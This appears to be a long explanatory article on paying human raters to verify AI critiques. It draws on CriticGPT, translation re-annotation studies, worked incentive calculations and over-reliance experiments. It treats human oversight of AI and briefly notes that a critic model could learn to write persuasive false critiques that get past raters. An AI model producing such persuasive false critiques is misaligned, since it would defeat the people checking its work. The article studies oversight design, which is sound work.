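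Caps and reputations both depend on each person having only one account, and the related internet addresses that Xu and Malkin found suggest that a payer can't assume this. Deposits avoid the problem because someone with ten accounts has to put up ten deposits. A payer could sensibly combine deposits with reputations by asking newcomers for a small deposit, returning it for any report of a real bug, and waiving it once they have a few confirmed finds.

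curl has instead tried to spread the work. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. The drawback is that attackers can read these reports too. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words rather than paste in a long AI-written explanation, which moves a few minutes of work back to the sender.

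The curl project is mainly short of people to check and fix the flaws others report, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers. In the example above, the $500 once paid to a finder would pay for checking three more reports.

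## Paying raters to accept, reject or check an AI's critiques

The people who sent machine-written reports to curl chose their own tools, but a payer can also run a model and give its critiques to the raters. Raters then start with a list of claimed flaws and can accept or reject each one immediately, or check it first. Accepting a claim without checking takes a second, while checking may take several minutes, and the payer can't tell from the verdict which the rater did.

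### CriticGPT

The best-documented early example is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues tested it with contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience. In assisted tasks, the form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom edited them or added their own.

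The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they could count how many known bugs the critiques caught. Contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and confirmed that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug, and tended to rate their own too highly.

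CriticGPT caught many more of these inserted bugs than contractors working alone. To test people and the critic together, the researchers used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier rater had found. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than those without it, and raters preferred the assisted critiques about 60% of the time. But the assisted critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own.

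The contractors helped mostly by deleting parts of CriticGPT's critiques. Assisted critiques contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques people wrote unaided, presumably because contractors left in some of CriticGPT's false claims.

The critic claimed problems in some of the "flawless" ChatGPT training data mentioned earlier, and people who read these critiques agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by that much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference must come from selection, since the critic had picked out the suspicious answers. False critiques could also add to it, because a rater who believes one lowers the rating.

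The critic didn't significantly help contractors pick which of two programs correctly solved a hard contest problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code, and the critic often missed the bug too.

### Translators and an AI's error marks

CriticGPT dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Later experiments with professional translators show in more detail how people handle claimed errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), translators working for Google reviewed translations in which a person or a machine had already marked the errors. They could keep, change or delete each mark and add new ones. Nobody told them where the marks came from. The table gives the results for Chinese to English.

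| Source of the earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added per 100 earlier marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30 |
| Another translator | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59 |
| An AI | 48% | 23% | 29% | 174 |

The translators altered the AI's marks most. They didn't know the marks came from an AI, so they must have been judging them on their merits. They also added far more marks than CriticGPT's contractors did. People working from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as these AI systems did, so the translators had more to add.

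The researchers also planted false marks on words that no translator had objected to, and expected translators to keep almost none of them. On average, translators kept 13% in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. The median translator kept 9% and 14%, respectively, but one kept 79%. Most of these professionals, who were paid ordinary market wages with no special incentive, checked the marks reasonably well, but at least one apparently did not.

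### What each payment rule rewards

A rater who cares only about money is a useful worst case. The calculations below are worked examples with assumed figures, not experimental results.

Suppose a share *r* of the critiques is right. The rater knows *r* but can't tell which critiques are false without checking them. Checking a critique costs *c* = $2 (four minutes at $30 an hour) and always shows whether it is right. Accepting or rejecting a critique unread costs nothing. The payer later learns which critiques were right.

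The table shows what the rater gains from 100 critiques, 80 of which are right. The gain from checking them all is net of $200 for the rater's time.

| Payment rule | Accepts all unread | Rejects all unread | Checks all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 per verdict | **$300** | **$300** | $100 |
| $3 per accepted critique | **$300** | $0 | $40 |
| $3 per confirmed flaw | **$240** | $0 | $40 |
| $3 per confirmed flaw, −$15 per false critique accepted | −$60 | $0 | **$40** |
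| $15 per correct verdict | $1,200 | $300 | **$1,300** |
| $3 per rejected critique | $0 | **$300** | −$140 |
| $15 per false critique rejected | $0 | **$300** | $100 |
| $15 per false critique rejected, −$3 per right critique rejected | $0 | $60 | **$100** |

Paying a rater for each accepted critique leads the rater to accept everything. A flaw bonus, paid only for accepted critiques that prove right, has the same effect. If the bonus is *B*, accepting a critique unread earns *r* × *B* on average, and checking it first earns *r* × *B* − *c*. Checking leaves the rater $2 worse off, however large the bonus, because it can only prevent the rater from accepting a false critique, and this rule has no penalty for accepting one.

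Now add a penalty *F* for accepting a false critique. The averages become:

accept unread: *r* × *B* − (1 − *r*) × *F*

check: *r* × *B* − *c*

Checking is better than accepting unread if

(1 − *r*) × *F* > *c*

The penalty must therefore exceed $10 when 80% of critiques are right and $40 when 95% are. The bonus doesn't affect these minimums, but if *r* × *B* is less than *c*, the rater does best to reject everything and avoid both the work and the penalty. At *r* = 0.8, the bonus must exceed $2.50.

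Paying *v* for each correct verdict gives the same threshold. Accepting a critique unread earns *r* × *v* and checking it earns *v* − *c*, so checking is better if (1 − *r*) × *v* > *c*. This holds as long as accepting is the better blind guess. If most critiques are false, a lazy rater will reject them all, and checking is better if *r* × *v* > *c*.

But the accuracy bonus is much more expensive. At *r* = 0.95, the payer would owe a careful rater $4,000 for 100 verdicts that took $200 worth of time, and a rater who accepted everything unread would still get $3,800. As with the flaw bonus, the payer could replace most of the reward with a penalty, offering $2 for a right verdict and deducting $38 for a wrong one. The careful rater would then cost $200, but raters might not accept those terms.

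### Pay per rejection

If raters earn money for every critique they reject, they will reject everything. A payer who worries about blind acceptance might still choose this scheme, since a rejection at least suggests that the rater read the critique. Paying only for rejections of false critiques doesn't stop raters from rejecting everything, because they still get paid for every false one.

A small penalty for rejecting a right critique does solve it. Let *D* be the reward for rejecting a false critique and *G* the penalty for rejecting a right one. Checking is the best choice if both of these hold:

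(1 − *r*) × *D* > *c*

*r* × *G* > *c*

At *r* = 0.8, *D* must exceed $10 and *G* must exceed $2.50. At *r* = 0.95, *D* must exceed $40 but *G* only about $2.11. At these thresholds, a careful rater earns about $200 per 100 critiques in both cases, which just covers their time. This seems more practical than a $40 penalty because the rater can now win the large sum. But the income is erratic. When only five critiques in 100 are false, a careful rater could work for an hour or two and earn nothing, so the scheme would also need some base pay.

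### How often critiques are right

The thresholds depend heavily on *r*, which varies between critics and tasks. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked 316 mistakes that an AI had claimed to find in published AI papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. At a checking cost of $2, *F* would have to exceed about $12. In *Med-CoDE* (2025), about 91% of 265 model-written critiques of medical answers were judged accurate, which implies a threshold of about $21 at the same checking cost. That model could see the correct answer, so its task was easier than a critic's usually is.

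A payer who estimates *r* from a small sample can badly misjudge the penalty needed. In *One note in three* (2026), an AI looked for errors in clinical notes written by other AI systems, and a human check upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings. That gives an estimated *r* of 95.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.3% to 99.2%. The penalty must exceed $9 if *r* is 77.3%, and $250 if it is 99.2%.

The instructions also affect what a lazy rater would do. For the 45 scanner reports that curl received, *r* is 91% if any bug counts, so a lazy rater would accept everything. If only vulnerabilities count, *r* is 11% and a lazy rater would reject everything.

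A better critic can also undo a scheme that used to work. With a $3 flaw bonus and a $15 penalty, the rater in the table checks the critiques at *r* = 0.8. At *r* = 0.95, accepting 100 critiques unread earns $210 and checking them earns $85. The payer hasn't changed anything, but the rater now has no reason to check. (Planting wrong AI outputs, as *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes, makes the incentive depend on how often the payer plants them instead.)

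Checking an AI's critiques sometimes costs more than it saves. If accepting a false critique does $20 of damage and 95% of critiques are right, a $2 check prevents $1 of damage on average, so the payer would do better to accept the critiques without hiring anyone.

OpenAI's engineers reason similarly about which critiques to show people at all. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), they describe a successor to CriticGPT that reviews proposed code changes. They want each comment to maximise

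P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They accept that the reviewer will miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. Because false critiques are then rarer, someone paying raters needs a larger penalty to make them check. The critic also leaves more flaws unmentioned.

Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure can't be used as an estimate of *r*, because an author may ignore a correct comment about something trivial or act on a wrong one. Unlike paid raters, authors also have to live with the code, which gives them an additional reason to check the comments.

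### Convincing critiques and doubtful ones

Raters can usually tell that some critiques are more doubtful than others. Suppose two-thirds of the critiques look convincing and are right 95% of the time, while the rest look doubtful and are right half the time. A $12 penalty is more than the $4 needed to make the rater check the doubtful critiques, but less than the $40 needed for the convincing ones. The rater will therefore check the doubtful third and accept the others unread, even though $12 would be enough if every critique had the average 80% chance of being right.

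This is a reasonably good result, because the rater stops five-sixths of the false critiques with a third of the checking time. If the penalty equals the payer's loss from a false critique, the rater will check exactly the critiques the payer would want checked. But the false critiques that get through may be the persuasive ones, and if the payer trains the next critic on the verdicts, that critic will learn to write more of them.

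### Making a check cheaper

The payer can reduce the checking cost *c* instead of raising the penalty *F*. If a critique comes with a test that the rater can run in one minute, checking costs 50 cents and the penalty needed at *r* = 0.95 falls from $40 to $10.

Judging a critique is sometimes quicker than judging from scratch. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people took about 22 minutes to answer questions from an English exam themselves and about 15 to review an AI's critiques at a later stage. But on mathematics questions, people reviewing a weaker model's critiques were right only 56% of the time.

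What the rater sees also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked Prolific participants to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. They varied how much of an AI fact-checker's work each group saw, and focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about.

Unassisted people were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the AI fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. They did better than unassisted people when the hidden verdict was correct and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

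Raters who are shown only evidence have no verdict to accept lazily, which makes this approach a good addition to any pay scheme. But the benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had become more accurate with practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

Payers can also make rejection expensive by accident. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 Prolific workers decided whether supposed AI readings of emissions tables were correct. Half of them had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. Those workers rejected fewer readings, which meant accepting more wrong ones but also disputing fewer right ones, and their accuracy hardly changed. (A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.)

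In the model, if each rejection takes two more minutes of a rater's time, worth $1, the penalty for accepting a false critique has to rise by $1 to offset this. The effect on a real rater may be larger, since the extra work is certain and the penalty is not. A payer who asks raters to explain each rejection in writing should probably ask them to explain each acceptance too.

### Flaws the critic missed

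None of these rules gives the rater any reason to look beyond the critic's list. Suppose 5% of items contain a flaw the critic missed, as they would if a critic found half of the ten flaws in the running example. A six-minute search costs the rater $3 and finds half of these flaws. A bonus for each one makes the search worthwhile only if

0.05 × 0.5 × bonus > $3

so it must exceed $120. The $50 flaw bonus from the earlier example would bring in $1.25 per search. Paying $120 for every confirmed flaw would be wasteful, because the 80 right critiques in the table would then cost $9,600. The payer needs a low rate for flaws on the critic's list and a high one for flaws that aren't.

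The two rates let a rater cheat by rejecting a correct critique and then reporting the same flaw in different words, which earns $120 instead of $3. The payer should therefore keep a copy of the AI's critiques and pay the low rate for any report that would be resolved by the same fix as one of them.

Searching is also risky, because a rater who spends $60 worth of time searching 20 items has about a 60% chance of finding nothing.

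The payer can reduce the bonus by assigning raters to claims where the AI is likely to have missed an error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an AI that checked claims about heart treatment against official guidelines. Based on a blind expert review of 100 claims the AI had passed, an estimated 3.2% of all the claims it passed were wrong. The errors were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

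In a random sample, 2.2% of the passed claims were wrong. Among passed claims on which a second AI judge had disagreed with the first, 27.3% were wrong. If a $3 search found half the errors in each group, the bonus for finding an error would have to exceed about $273 for the random claims and $22 for the disputed ones to make searching worthwhile.

AI reviewers are also more likely to miss some kinds of flaw than others. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in research papers. All the AI reviewers it tested struggled with errors of omission, and seven of the 100 errors were not found by any reviewer. A rater who looks only for what an answer has left out may need much less than six minutes.

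It is hard to tell from ordinary work whether raters are searching for errors the AI missed, because raters who search and find nothing submit the same work as raters who don't search. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), translators usually added nothing to passages where the AI had marked no errors. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI had found nearly everything, and suggested skipping such passages to save up to 24% of the budget, but the translators may have stopped looking.

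Zouhar and colleagues partly answered this. They planted errors that the AI left unmarked, and translators with AI help marked 71% of them, compared with 56% for translators without it, so the assisted translators were reading the text. But the example they print is glaring, with squirrels mentioned in a sentence about a postponed meeting, and the translators might have missed a subtler error.

### Pride, dismissal and imperfect checks

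Most people are less cynical than the rater in these calculations, and many would feel bad about approving a critique they hadn't read. If a rater would pay $1.50 to avoid that feeling, the effective cost of a check falls to 50 cents, and the penalty needed falls to $2.50 at *r* = 0.8 and $10 at *r* = 0.95.

Payers may rely on raters' own motivation more than they realise. For *PaperCritic* (2026), annotators who judged the quality of individual points in reviews of scientific papers received a flat £46 for two to three hours, whatever they decided. Google's translators were also on plain wages, and most of them deleted most of the false marks. But AI help may weaken this motivation. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with an AI felt less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that standard pay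 schemes don't account for such effects.

The threat of losing the job works like a penalty. When OpenAI's contractors compared critiques, a more experienced reviewer looked at a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. Suppose the job is worth $1,000 to a rater, and each accepted false critique that a reviewer catches raises the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points. Accepting a false critique then costs the rater $14 on average, which is enough to make checking worthwhile at *r* = 0.8 but not at 0.95. The threat is weaker for a rater who expects the project to end soon.

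Checks are also less reliable in practice than in the model. Suppose a check exposes 75% of false critiques and leads the rater to reject 10% of correct ones by mistake. The 75% is roughly the rate at which Google's English-to-German translators removed or changed planted marks. With a $3 flaw bonus, the penalty must now exceed about $15 at *r* = 0.8 and $61 at *r* = 0.95.

Even experts find it difficult to spot an AI's errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience an AI's scores for teaching videos, including some scores the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts' agreement ratings distinguished the planted errors from sound scores with a probability of 0.77, when guessing would give 0.5. If a rater learns almost nothing from checking, as may have happened with the hard contest programs, no penalty will make checking worthwhile, and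 the rater will avoid the job or guess.

The payer's check can also be wrong, and large penalties make those mistakes expensive for honest raters. Suppose *r* = 0.95 and the payer wrongly classes 5% of the correct critiques as false, charging raters $40 for accepting each one. A careful rater then loses an average of $1.90 per critique, nearly as much as the check itself costs.

Such mistakes are plausible when the person making the final judgment can't see the flaw. *One note in three* describes a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided reported errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer flagged many that weren't there, and anyone who used the clinicians' verdicts to fine raters would need to know which.

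A second rater who reads the same critique is not an independent check. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who saw the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but a payer who settles disputes by asking another rater should hide the first rater's verdict and, where possible, have the second rater examine the work before reading the critique.

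## Experiments on bonuses and reliance on AI advice

The thresholds in the previous section were calculated, while this section covers experiments on how people respond to bonuses. Most of these experiments study over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have been better. Their results seem to conflict.

An experiment that pays everyone the same way can't show what difference the pay makes. Kaur and colleagues reviewed papers up to November 2023. One paid $1 for taking part and up to $1 more for accurate forecasts. Another gave bonuses only to the two annotators who made the most virtual money. More than 40% of the papers that described their pay offered no bonus. Participants in those studies lost no money by accepting a wrong answer, so their over-reliance may partly reflect the pay.

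### A bonus for independent work

*When Thinking Pays Off* models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. Let *q* be the chance that the AI is right and *p* the chance that the person would be right after doing the work. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and the work costs λ in time and effort. On average, the two choices pay:

accept: *q* × γ − (1 − *q*) × β

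work it out: *p* × γ − (1 − *p*) × β − λ

Accepting pays at least as well if

*q* ≥ *p* − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns $10, a wrong one costs nothing, and the work takes four minutes, worth $2. A rater who would be right 80% of the time then does best to accept any AI answer that is at least 60% likely to be right. The rater over-relies on the AI without making any error of reasoning. (The conditions for checking a critique in the previous section differ because a check there always settled the matter, whereas here the rater can do the work and still be wrong.)

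This gap of 20 percentage points becomes a problem when the payer has more at stake than the rater. If a right answer is worth $10 to each of them, raising the chance of one from 65% to 80% gains $1.50 but uses $2 of the rater's time, so the payer should also want the rater to accept the AI's answer.

To close it, the researchers propose a bonus θ for each right answer that the rater reaches independently. The condition for accepting becomes

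*q* ≥ *p* + (θ × *p* − λ) ÷ (γ + β)

The gap disappears when θ = λ ÷ *p*, which is $2.50 in the example.

The researchers tested this with 180 people on Prolific, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's label and how confident it was. Participants could accept the label or choose to answer for themselves, which brought up the 16 categories without the AI's label. Everyone received £1 for taking part, plus a sum for each right answer:

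| Group | Right after accepting the AI's label | Right after answering independently |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | 6p |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI less than 50% confident | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI more confident | 3p | 3p |

The AI labelled half the pictures correctly. It was right on ten that most people struggled with and wrong on ten that most people did well on. On the other ten, neither had an advantage.

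| | Baseline | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right answers where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| "Independent" answers that matched the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

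Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The researchers gave the most weight to participants who almost always or almost never accepted advice. In a simple average over the three kinds of picture, people accepted the label about 48% of the time without a bonus, and about 21% and 33% of the time with the two bonuses.

The evidence for an effect on overall accuracy is much weaker. The differences of about one percentage point are roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, an ordinary test would give a *t* value of about 0.5, and significance usually requires about 2. The researchers report values of 5 and 6 from their weighted test. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven points on pictures where people usually beat the AI, but even that gain would not be significant in an ordinary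 test.

### Collecting the bonus with the AI's answer

Some participants chose to answer independently but then submitted the AI's label to collect the bonus, and a few said so afterwards. The 45.4% figure for the flat-bonus group overstates how common this was, because it includes people who looked at the picture and honestly agreed with the AI.

For the ten pictures that the AI got right and most people found hard, the figures imply that people who answered for themselves were right about 30% of the time at baseline and about 77% of the time with the flat bonus. People can't have become that much better at recognising distorted pictures, so many must have remembered the AI's label and either copied it or used it as a hint.

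The pay table explains why. In both the flat-bonus and baseline groups, a participant who was willing to copy could earn 6p for a right answer with or without doing any work. The flat bonus gave copiers a reason to press a different button but no additional reason to look at the picture.

In the $10 example, copying brings back most of the gap that the bonus was supposed to close. A copier collects the $2.50 bonus whenever the AI is right, so doing the work pays more only if

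*q* < *p* − λ ÷ (γ + β + θ)

The rater who would be right 80% of the time will therefore copy any AI answer that is at least 64% likely to be right.

The targeted bonus encouraged more work because a right answer to a doubtful picture was worth 9p, even to someone willing to copy. It also made copying less attractive on those pictures, since the AI's label was probably wrong. More of the same budget therefore went to the pictures where effort could help most.

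But the work took time, and multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 at baseline and 17.0 with the flat bonus. On these figures, a payer who wants the most correct labels in five minutes would not choose the targeted bonus, but one who needs people to correct the AI might.

### An accuracy bonus for fact-checkers

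Jain and colleagues paid their fact-checkers by the hour and offered some of them a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The table gives the fact-checkers' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences described earlier.

| What raters saw | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI's search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
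| The same, plus its reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

(The unassisted figure without a bonus is 69.3% in one of the paper's charts, but 67.3% fits its detailed results better.)

None of these differences was statistically significant. For unassisted raters, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about seven, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but leaves open a smaller one that would still be useful.

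Unassisted raters with a bonus correctly judged 67.1% of the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, compared with 61.4% for those without a bonus. These sentences were also harder for people, so extra effort may have helped. However, the result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. These raters also never saw the AI's verdicts, so the result isn't evidence that bonuses reduce over-reliance.

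Raters who saw the AI's verdicts still followed the wrong ones. On sentences the AI had misjudged, their odds of being right were about a third of those of unassisted raters with the same bonus. Among raters without a bonus, the odds for those who saw the verdicts were a little under half of those for unassisted raters.

The comparison between assisted raters with and without a bonus has a further weakness, because the researchers ran the assisted bonus groups a week after the others. Raters in this pool improved with practice, although each group had different people.

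The 80% threshold may also have discouraged raters. A typical rater completed about 14 ratings an hour and would have needed 12 of them right to earn the bonus. If each rating is independently right 67.3% of the time, the chance of that is about 11%. A rater who stops at six ratings needs only five right and has a 36% chance. The scheme therefore rewards raters for doing fewer ratings as well as for doing them better.

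Still, the bonus led raters to spend longer on each sentence, with or without AI help. They apparently tried harder, but the extra time did little to improve their accuracy.

### Fifty cents for a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they gain from being right. In four of their five experiments, they tested this by measuring how often people accepted the AI's wrong suggestion about which of four exits led out of a maze.

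In the fourth experiment, 114 people on Prolific solved large 50-by-50 mazes. Each person did one block of mazes for one cent per right answer and another for 50 cents, in random order. Half saw only the AI's suggested exit, and the others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents than when it was one cent. The estimated difference was 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If that scale is log-odds, as the other estimates suggest, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the one-cent bonus.

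The sums at stake were still modest. Base pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. The AI was apparently wrong on 4 of the 16 mazes, so someone who accepted every suggestion would earn three-quarters of the bonuses. Finding every correct exit instead would add an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the high rate, equal to less than 40 seconds of base pay, and a quarter of a cent at the low rate, equal to less than a second.

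Highlighting the route had a larger effect (estimate 2.47, interval 1.72 to 3.36) than multiplying the bonus by 50. In an earlier experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes even easier to see, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. This supports the earlier suggestion to make checking easier, at least when a picture can make the mistake obvious.

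The 50-cent bonus may have a smaller effect outside this experiment, because each participant worked at both rates and could compare them. In the picture experiment described earlier, Yin and colleagues found that people responded to a change in the bonus but not to its size when it stayed the same. A rater who gets 50 cents from the start may therefore not work as hard as someone whose bonus has just risen from one cent. Each participant also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate, so the experiment measures the average response better than any individual's.

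### Losing money on wrong advice

A newer set of experiments included a penalty. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose a model and questions that it almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer.

In the versions with money at stake, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table compares participants with and without these stakes. They could ask the AI for advice in the first two experiments, and the advice appeared automatically in the third.

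| Experiment | Requests for advice, out of six | Right answers with AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, told about the stakes once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| 843 people, reminded before each question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| 853 people, advice shown automatically | No requests needed | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

Having money at stake improved accuracy in all three experiments, but it offset only part of the harm from access to the AI. In the first two experiments, people with neither AI access nor money at stake were right 28% of the time, while people with both were right only 17% and 16% of the time.

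Following the advice also lost participants money. In the first experiment, those with AI advice and money at stake answered 17% of the questions correctly and declined to answer about 2%, so they lost about six cents per question on average. They would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

Participants apparently didn't know this. Under these payments, a person should answer whenever they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI and stakes reported an average confidence of 73.5, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 100. If they meant this as a probability, answering was sensible given what they believed. The penalty changed how sure people had to be before answering, but they couldn't learn from it that the AI was unreliable.

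The design exaggerates the problem, because advice that is nearly always wrong is unusual and participants had reason to expect better. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments in which Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied the AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives didn't eliminate this pattern.

### Why the results differ

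The results conflict partly because the researchers counted different things. *When Thinking Pays Off* reports a large fall in reliance, measured by how often people pressed the button that accepts the AI's label. Vasconcelos and colleagues counted the wrong AI suggestions that people submitted. On pictures where the AI was wrong, participants with the flat bonus were no more accurate than the baseline group, much like the fact-checkers who saw the AI's verdicts. By that stricter standard, only the targeted bonus showed a gain, and the evidence for it is weak.

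The experiments also differed in other ways that could explain the results:

| Experiment | What earned the bonus | What another minute of work cost the participant | Could patience find the right answer? | People compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Thinking Pays Off* | Each right answer reached independently | Time for other pictures | Sometimes | 60 per group |
| Jain and colleagues | At least 80% right | Nothing, because pay was hourly | Sometimes | About 72 per group |
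| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Each right answer | The participant's own time | Almost always | 114, each at both rates |

Time pressure doesn't explain why the bonuses' effects differed. The fact-checkers' bonus had the least visible effect, although they had the least reason to hurry because they were paid by the hour and told to put quality before quantity. In the picture experiment, the time limit made it harder to work independently, but people still did so when it paid more.

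The form of the bonus may explain some of the difference. People solving mazes earned 50 cents for each additional right answer, whereas fact-checkers had to reach a threshold, so one more right answer might not change their bonus. But Ho and colleagues found that threshold bonuses worked in proofreading. The fact-checkers also slowed down, which suggests they were trying harder, and a badly placed threshold explains a lack of effort much better than it explains why extra effort achieved little.

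Whether effort can produce the right answer seems more important. Anyone who carefully traces a route through a maze can discover that it hits a wall, but a fact-checker may search for ten more minutes and find nothing decisive, or find a page that repeats the mistake. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

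Skill made more difference than the bonus among the fact-checkers. In the later round, more practised raters working unassisted were 74.1% accurate on the 280 difficult sentences, almost seven points higher than before, while the bonus had added 1.6 points. Some of the improvement may be due to which raters returned, but the result suggests that anyone paying for a similar task should consider spending on training before offering larger bonuses.

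Participants in the maze and picture experiments also saw the AI's verdict, so seeing it can't by itself explain the conflict. The information shown with the verdict may matter more. People could use the highlighted route to test the AI's suggestion quickly, whereas fact-checkers got a written explanation with reasons to believe it. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, though not overall. A payer could similarly show a rater each critique with the best case against it.

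People in the maze experiment had also seen the AI make mistakes. They practised with it beforehand and learned after each maze whether their answer was right. The fact-checkers received warnings that the AI could be wrong, which is less informative. Nobody varied people's experience of the AI's mistakes while holding the bonus constant, so the effect of that experience is unknown, but the confidence of the people answering film questions suggests it could be large.

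The samples were too small to rule out any of these explanations. The picture and fact-checking experiments could easily have missed a gain of three or four points in overall accuracy. The maze experiment was more likely to detect an effect because it compared each person's own results across conditions.

### From right answers to confirmed flaws

These experiments paid for right answers or independent work, not for finding flaws. Under an accuracy bonus, most of the money goes to people for agreeing with an AI that is already right. In the maze experiment, a payer could have paid the 50 cents only when a participant rejected a wrong suggestion and named the correct exit. Checking would still have earned participants up to 12.5 cents more per maze on average, but the payer would have owed at most a quarter as much in bonuses.

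That saving doesn't fully carry over to critiques. Someone who rejects a suggested exit still has three others to choose from, but rejecting a critique is already a complete verdict. The payer would therefore still need the previous section's penalty for rejecting correct critiques.

Targeting the bonus creates a similar difficulty. A payer could offer more for checking critiques that the AI critic is unsure about, but raters would then learn from the size of the bonus which critiques to doubt. In the picture experiment, this information wasn't enough to earn the 9p, because participants also had to find the right category among 16. But a rater who only has to accept or reject a critique could rely on the bonus size instead of checking.

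Targeting also depends on how well the critic's confidence predicts its accuracy. The researchers in the picture experiment adjusted the AI's confidence scores using separate pictures before they set the bonuses. A payer would need a sample of critiques known to be right or wrong to do the same, and would have to repeat the adjustment when the critic changes. If the critic is confident about a false critique, the targeted scheme pays nothing extra for catching the mistake.

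Bonuses for independent work are the hardest to transfer to flaw-finding. In the picture experiment, the researchers could see which button people pressed but not whether they had thought about the picture. A payer who rewards raters for finding flaws "without the AI" has the same problem, especially if the raters can remember the AI's critiques or run another model at home. Under the earlier rule of paying only for confirmed flaws that the payer's own model missed, the payer doesn't need to know how the rater found them.

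## Keeping raters attentive when the AI is rarely wrong

In the experiments on reliance, the AI was wrong on half of the pictures and apparently a quarter of the mazes, so anyone who looked carefully soon found a mistake. A rater who works with a very good model might approve a thousand answers before finding one. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the resulting "human-AI contracting paradox", in which getting people to check an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable.

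### Paying for right answers

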